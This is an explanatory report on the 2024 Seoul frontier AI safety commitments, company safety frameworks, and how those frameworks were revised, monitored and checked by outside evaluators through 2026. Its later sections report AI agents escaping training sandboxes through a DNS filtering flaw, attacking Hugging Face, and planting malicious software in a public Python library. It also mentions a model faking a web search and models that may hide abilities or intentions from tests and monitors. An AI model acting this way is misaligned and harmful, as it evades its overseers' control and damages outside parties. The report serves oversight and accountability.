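Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. One paragraph of the text repeats all eight White House commitments as "current best practices". Each company also made a new promise to decide in advance how much risk would be too much, and not to build or release a model that exceeded that limit.

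### What the companies agreed to

AGORA's copy of the Seoul text groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. Companies should manage their models' risks (I to V), be accountable for doing so (VI), and be open about it with outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

| | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Which tests to run, and whether to use outsiders' results |
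| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and check whether a model has reached them | The thresholds, and whom to consult about them |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | The safeguards |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold | Whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
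| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Who is in charge, and what is sufficient |
| VII | Be open with the public about how it carries out I to VI | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its risks and its compliance | Whether to involve any |

The first four commitments work as a sequence. A company assesses a model and compares the risk with its threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. It goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguards would be enough, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

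That last promise goes well beyond anything in the White House text. It attracted most of the praise in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitment to halt models that pose extreme risks, but said regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Beth Barnes, founder of the non-profit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was glad that so many companies had agreed to set "red lines".

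### One exact promise and many open ones

The only promise with a deadline was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had published one.

The text also calls for each company's framework to explain how the company chose its thresholds and to give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable. It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, though the text doesn't specify who should be able to do this.

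Companies define severe harm very differently. For OpenAI, it means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's definition for misuse of its models is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports both definitions and finds that no company had stated how likely such a harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. This omission matters because a one-in-ten chance calls for very different safeguards than a one-in-a-million chance.

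The thresholds also differ for the same danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes each company's wording on biological and chemical weapons:

- Anthropic's lower threshold is a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
- OpenAI's lower threshold is a model that gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
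- Meta's top threshold, at which it would stop development if safeguards failed, is a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of its threat scenarios.

OpenAI compares its models with a fixed baseline, while Meta's baseline changes as rivals release new models. However dangerous a Meta model is, it no longer uniquely enables anything once a rival has released a model that offers the same help.

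Other companies allow themselves similar flexibility. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues studied allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that it would then also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, has made the related argument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. This reasoning is sound for one company at a time, but if every company measures itself against the others, each relaxation makes the next easier to justify, and the industry can end up at a level of risk that no company would have chosen at the start. The Seoul text contains no explicit exception for competitors' actions.

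A company can also change its thresholds. In early 2025 xAI published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Its Grok 4 model, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, released in August, no longer contained them.

### Who published a framework

Several frameworks are older than the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI had one by the end of that year. The deadline probably mattered for other companies. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and xAI's draft came out the same month. METR's comparison of frameworks covered three companies in its first edition, in August 2024, and 12 in its December 2025 edition.

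The Midas Project (2025) graded all 16 original signatories at the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Mistral had published no framework. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. These grades reflect one campaigning group's judgement of quality as well as compliance, so they do not show how many companies had met the deadline.

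METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, is a better guide to that. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original 16, and the status of the 20 signatories was as follows.

| Status | Original signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
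| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised how it already governed its use of AI but did not set out a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The promise to publish a framework had no exception for companies behind the frontier, and both companies knew what they were building when they signed. This weakens any defence that they do not build frontier models, the only kind the Seoul text covers.

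Twelve frameworks from 20 companies is a much better result than CISA got from its pledge. By spring 2025, only about 17 of that pledge's some 300 signatories had reports that were easy to find. The Seoul group was small and closely watched, which must have helped. Each company also had to produce a specific kind of document by a set date, so a missing framework was easy to notice.

METR's count of 12 seems to be the latest complete one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, still advised Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish a full framework, so at least two original signatories were almost 16 months late. Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI and MiniMax were not among the nine companies in the index, so their position in late 2026 is less clear.

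*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports Mistral's defence that the index penalised open-source work. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. These advantages don't explain the missing framework. Mistral can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, which makes it more important to decide beforehand which models would be too dangerous to release.

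Not every published framework contains everything the companies agreed to in Seoul, either. METR checked the 12 frameworks for common elements. Nine had thresholds based on a model's abilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold. Nvidia, for example, scores risks by likelihood, severity and how easy they are to observe. But a framework with no condition for halting a model's development or deployment, such as Cohere's, leaves out the most important promise in the text.

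### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who carried out their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from a proposal that three of the study's authors had helped write, which adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. They fall into four areas with equal weight:

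- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that.
- **Risk treatment** covers its safeguards, and how it checks that they work.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

Each criterion has a seven-step scale, from 0% if the framework doesn't mention the subject to 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Definite promises score higher than those qualified with words like "may" or "as appropriate". For example, one criterion is whether a company has described the most harm it would accept from each kind of risk. Meta scored 75% because it lists specific catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google scored 10% because its framework refers to a "heightened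 risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase.

One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency, and the team published a quotation and its reasoning for each score.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
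| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
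| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median was 18%. The frameworks did best on describing how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the 12 scored at least 50%. The weakest areas include several that matter for hidden defects:

- On finding previously unknown kinds of risk, nine companies scored 0% and the other three scored 10%. Their frameworks mostly describe tests for dangers already on a list.
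- On safeguards against loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its developer's control, the median was 6%.
- On letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference, all 12 scored 0%.
- On halting development if safeguards fall short, the best score was 50%. Even xAI, which was among the four companies to reach it, wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

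These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Nuclear power and aviation developed their methods over decades, often by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They estimated how much was already feasible by scoring a hypothetical company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, since committees and auditors are familiar in other industries, but only 39% on analysis, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do some of that work well.

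The scores measure only what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company with strong internal safeguards would score badly if its framework was short. A company would also score well for an impressive framework that it ignored. xAI, for instance, had promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but released Grok 4 without a safety report. The scores also don't measure how good a process is, so a company gets credit for setting a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model.

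Some of the rankings depend on what is being scored. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The published reasoning lets readers check whether G42 deserved its marks, but an independent scorer would have been better. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its framework that it has since replaced. That score isn't comparable with the 80% from Wang and colleagues, who looked for evidence that companies had kept the White House commitments.

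The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view after seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which covered the companies' conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic again came first, with a C+. The institute concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so the grades may be stricter than other experts would give. The missing elements are easier to verify than the grades, and they match what Stelling and colleagues found in the text of the frameworks.

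### Misuse by people and flaws in the model

Most frameworks are better developed for misuse, where a model helps someone who wants to cause harm, than for alignment flaws. An alignment flaw is a problem in the model itself, present even if every user means well. Frameworks usually call this "misalignment" or discuss it as a cause of "loss of control".

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework separates the two more clearly than most frameworks do. For misuse, it sets thresholds for how much a model could help people attack computers, manipulate others on a large scale, or make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reaches one, Google considers safeguards against harmful use and a matching security level for the weights, based on a scale by the research organisation RAND. Stelling and colleagues gave Google credit for explaining why a stolen model at each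 level would be dangerous.

For misalignment, Google's thresholds concern "instrumental reasoning", which is roughly a model's ability to work out steps towards a goal of its own, including how to get around human oversight. At the lower level, Google might argue that the model cannot reason in this way without Google's monitoring detecting it. For the higher level, Google says only that it is "actively researching approaches". It describes the misalignment thresholds as exploratory and does not say how much of this risk it would accept, so the Seoul promise to stop at an intolerable risk is hard to apply here.

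OpenAI's framework has a similar imbalance. It sets three aims against misuse: the model should resist attempts to trick it, the company should detect harmful use, and only vetted people should get access to the riskiest abilities. For misalignment, it lists five conditions that would be reassuring, such as the model being unable to carry out tasks on its own. Stelling and colleagues gave this part 50% for evidence that such safeguards are sufficient, the highest score of any company. They did not score it higher because the conditions describe good behaviour without a way to measure it.

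Part of the difference is that alignment flaws are harder to test for than weak safeguards against misuse. A company can hire people to attack its misuse safeguards, count how often they succeed, and fix the gaps. When it tests for alignment flaws, the model might hide what it can do or behave better because it is being tested. Developers can avoid the problem for a while by showing that a model is not capable enough to cause severe harm, whatever it is inclined to do. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and a developer then has to show either that its controls would stop a misaligned model or that the model is not misaligned.

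Many frameworks hardly address the question. In METR's comparison, only Google, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control as a category of risk, and xAI sets no limit for it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon list abilities such as automating AI research, which would make an alignment flaw more dangerous but are not flaws in themselves. Meta and G42 covered only dangers from people, although the Future of Life Institute reported that Meta's framework had provisions on loss of control by mid-2026. Cohere explicitly rejected autonomy risks, saying that research on them was too immature. The evidence on these risks is less settled than the evidence on cyberattacks, but a framework for severe risks ought to explain how the company would notice if that changed.

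The frameworks also leave out minor alignment flaws by design, because the Seoul commitments cover only severe risks. In OpenAI's "calculator hacking" case, a model behaved as if it had run a web search when it had not, and this would not have come near any threshold in these documents. A developer could follow its framework perfectly and still release a model with many such flaws.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

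On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model so far, without a safety report. Within days it made the model available to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. Nolan and Kahn's *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025), a later TIME article, and PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* together give most of the sequence of events.

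- **2 April:** A spokesperson for Google DeepMind told *Fortune* that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". Google would publish one when it launched the model fully.
- **9 April:** *Fortune* reported that Google had not answered its questions about whether the British or US government's AI safety institutes had tested the model.
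- **16 April:** Google published a short report with a brief section on safety, 22 days after the release.
- **28 April:** Google added a 17-page document with test results. It found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.
- **29 August:** Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI.

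Google denied the accusation. In a statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the company said it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). It also told TIME that it had shared the model with three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it gave the model to the British institute only after the public release.

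PauseAI argued that Google had broken the spirit of commitment I and the letter of commitment VIII. Commitment I requires a company to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had run its own tests before deployment, and the text sets no deadline for publishing them. If Google's account is accurate, it kept to the wording of commitment I, but the public could not check this in the weeks when people were already using the model.

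The complaint about commitment VIII is stronger. Google had promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing its models. That wording allows a company to involve no outsiders, but the company must still say so. Google took five months to answer the question, though one sentence would have been enough. It could still argue that the text doesn't require an explanation for each model or by any particular date, so PauseAI slightly overstates the case in calling this an explicit violation.

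Google's weakest argument was that the release was experimental. The Seoul text does not define deployment, but offering a model to hundreds of millions of people is deployment in any ordinary sense. Google had also promised the White House to publish reports on significant new models, and Nolan and Kahn thought that promise almost certainly covered this model.

The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every government agency and outside tester involved, with the dates of their tests. Each step would fill a gap in the Seoul text that had made the dispute possible.

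Companies other than Google have also released models before or without a safety report. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool that carries out research online, 22 days after releasing it. TIME reported in August 2025 that xAI had still published no safety report on Grok 4, which came out in July. OpenAI declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many tests. The Seoul definition supports that reading, but under it a company can release a widely used model without a report as long as it also has a more capable model.

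Neither the Seoul text nor the frameworks set a penalty for a late report, and the main consequence for Google was bad publicity. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation. Governments have nevertheless continued to seek such commitments. In September 2026, Google and five other companies signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December, Google and other developers also agreed to ten principles for responsible AI, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

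## How AI developers revised their promises and let in outside evaluators

Under the Seoul commitments, each company writes its own safety framework and can later revise it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised theirs, making some duties stricter and others easier to meet or dependent on what rivals do. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its training, and both companies gave outside evaluators access to internal systems.

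### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if their abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. By 2025, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor reached the same level of danger first. Anthropic then revised the policy three more times.

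| Revision | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme, and two thresholds for automating AI research in place of one | |
| May 2025 | | Security standard no longer has to stop the most dangerous insiders |
| February 2026 | Regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases, and a public list of safety goals | No firm promise to stop if other companies carry on |

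Anthropic made the May 2025 change about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that security standard to. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected to the weaker requirement and its timing. The change may have been reasonable, since employees with wide access are very hard to guard against. But when a company eases a rule just before it has to meet it, outsiders have little reason to rely on its later promises.

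The February 2026 revision went much further. Anthropic dropped its firm promise to stop and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. TIME reported that Anthropic would delay a model if the company's leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic said it revised its promises because tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to regulate, and no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors went ahead would help nobody. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the public reports but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

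Kaplan's argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to one company. But the older exception applied only if a competitor had become dangerous or was about to, whereas the new condition depends on Anthropic's own view of whether it is ahead. If three companies are close together, each can honestly believe that it is not ahead, so none has to wait. Anthropic, however, argued in August 2026 that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

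### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with a new version in April 2025. Both versions made a model's release depend on its safeguards and restricted the development of models at the highest level of danger, which OpenAI calls "Critical".

The 2025 version was looser in other ways. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would address it through its product rules. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, pointed out that the company had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had not listed this among the changes. Those tests matter for finding hidden defects because fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular purpose, can bring out abilities that the original model did not show.

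OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced another revision of its framework, this time to make the rules stricter. Axios noted that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had since told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

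A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally, the documents would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this standard aspirational, but the proposal would extend the framework to a stage of training that most safety promises barely cover.

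### Why OpenAI paused its training

In July 2026, OpenAI staff were trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended staff access to the model and used the failures to write new tests, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

Two larger problems led to the first pause in training. OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

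OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

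The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, gives the fullest account. An AI agent practising a search task in a closed environment used the search tool it had, then tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then exploited a weakness in how the environment filtered DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numbers, to contact a public chatbot.

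OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, but kept ChatGPT and the service for outside developers running. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, but it did not restart the affected run, even though the run's rewards already penalised this kind of escape. It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on its intended task. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

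The August pause is the better evidence that a written promise can constrain a company. OpenAI had promised to apply safeguards while developing a Critical model, and it paused on preliminary evidence that Astra might be one, at what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. But the Hugging Face attack might have forced it to act anyway, so it is hard to say how much the framework contributed. The agent's escape in September did not depend on crossing any threshold. OpenAI's response went beyond its new rules, which only required staff to pause the activity that had caused the alert.

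Both pauses were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end them. Axios pointed out in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but not stopping.

Anthropic argued at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, but its own record that summer makes this hard to accept in full. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had left a test environment. An outside partner's network settings were at fault. The models got into real servers, and in one case put malicious software in a public library for Python programmers. Two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

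### The rules that followed

After the first pause, OpenAI began to monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at or above a certain capability. Before then it had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. The new monitoring works in stages:

1. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step of its output.
2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators look at what the model did, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
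3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding a problem.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The added cost is good evidence that the promise was serious, since a company gains nothing from it in the market. However, Fortune (2026) noted a known weakness of the method, which is that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

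After the second pause, OpenAI stopped giving frontier models any live internet access during training, a change it had announced by 23 October (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The next month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for each stage of a model's development and use. During research, the company's strongest models continually search the closed environment for ways out. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system can also cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

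These rules are much more exact than most of what companies wrote for Seoul. Anyone with access to the system could time the 35 seconds or count the alerts that went unanswered for half an hour. But only OpenAI can give outsiders that access.

### What METR can see at Anthropic

Outside evaluators had tested AI models for years, usually by trying an early copy before release. METR went further in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, along with their raw written reasoning.

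METR also reviewed the risk reports that Anthropic had begun to publish. The first, from February, covered the danger of AI automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had based its judgement of its models' abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report after the review. For another review, completed in October, Anthropic could redact anything it liked or veto publication, but it did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Readers of a review done on these terms have to trust that the company would also have allowed an unfavourable one to be published.

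In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to let evaluators work inside the company permanently. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, much as CISA had once wanted a civil-society organisation to do for its pledge. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea at once. The arrangement that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October works as follows:

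- **People.** Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on equipment that the company provides.
- **Access.** They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.
- **Publication.** METR publishes its assessments and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- **Redaction.** Anthropic can require narrow redactions. It has said that some information about its safety work could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

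Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, illustrates what private information can add. Anthropic had written in its public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a passage from the private version in which Anthropic called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

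Readers of the public report could not have reached that conclusion themselves. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing evidence mattered. Brinsa complained that the public got the verdict without the evidence. Readers no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone, though he is right that they still have to trust METR.

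### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September Altman promised that evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Ten days later OpenAI set out principles for their work, including one that gave the company time to fix problems before evaluators published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Researchers who find a flaw in software usually give its maker the same chance.

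OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. Each has a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
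| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and the gaming of rewards | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

METR's task is close to a direct search for alignment flaws, because it covers failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR had already found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and the two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of it.

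*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on which Apollo can publish its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

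Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is just as open about the pilot's limits. It says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish any results about such models. This is a serious restriction because the most capable models are often still unreleased. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, and Transluce can also take disputes there.

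Other researchers made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees. She thought interviews were important because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. None of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

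OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI had chosen credible partners and may well have kept its promise to the White House to work with outside evaluators, but had not kept Altman's promise.

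The first public dispute came within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had taken the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

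Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. OpenAI had promised Apollo access to "selected" models and training checkpoints, which left room for a narrow selection. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions publicly, and that term proved useful because it let people learn about the problem in December, without waiting for a final report.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can end it

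Both companies chose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who work in its offices, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is normal for people who handle secrets, but it also gives the company a way to keep out critics.

Transluce has been the most explicit about pay. It takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. METR has previously evaluated models without charging developers, though it accepted free access and computing credits. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought Goodfire's work looked much like a contractor's, and he cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

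Financial independence does not guarantee that an evaluator is an effective check. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company to be one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. However, few people without these ties have the skills to do the evaluations, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold is evidence that it would not simply approve what it saw.

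Gyges also objected that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The terms Anthropic announced a month later did not resolve this objection. Unlike banks, which cannot remove their supervisors, AI developers let evaluators in by choice. Apollo's and Transluce's access at OpenAI ends after a fixed period unless the company agrees to extend it. In the meantime, OpenAI decides on each request Transluce makes for wider access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal would at least embarrass the company somewhat.

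Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, doubted that evaluators had much to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she wrote that companies seldom make structured safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Her point applies fully to the broad claim that a model has no dangerous alignment flaw, which an evaluator might be unable to confirm even with complete access, but it applies less to rules such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit.

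Other developers have gone less far. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot in early 2026, and Google signed the White House's September commitment on independent audits. But by early December, Google, Meta and xAI did not appear to have announced any evaluators working inside their companies.

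## Laws that made parts of these promises binding

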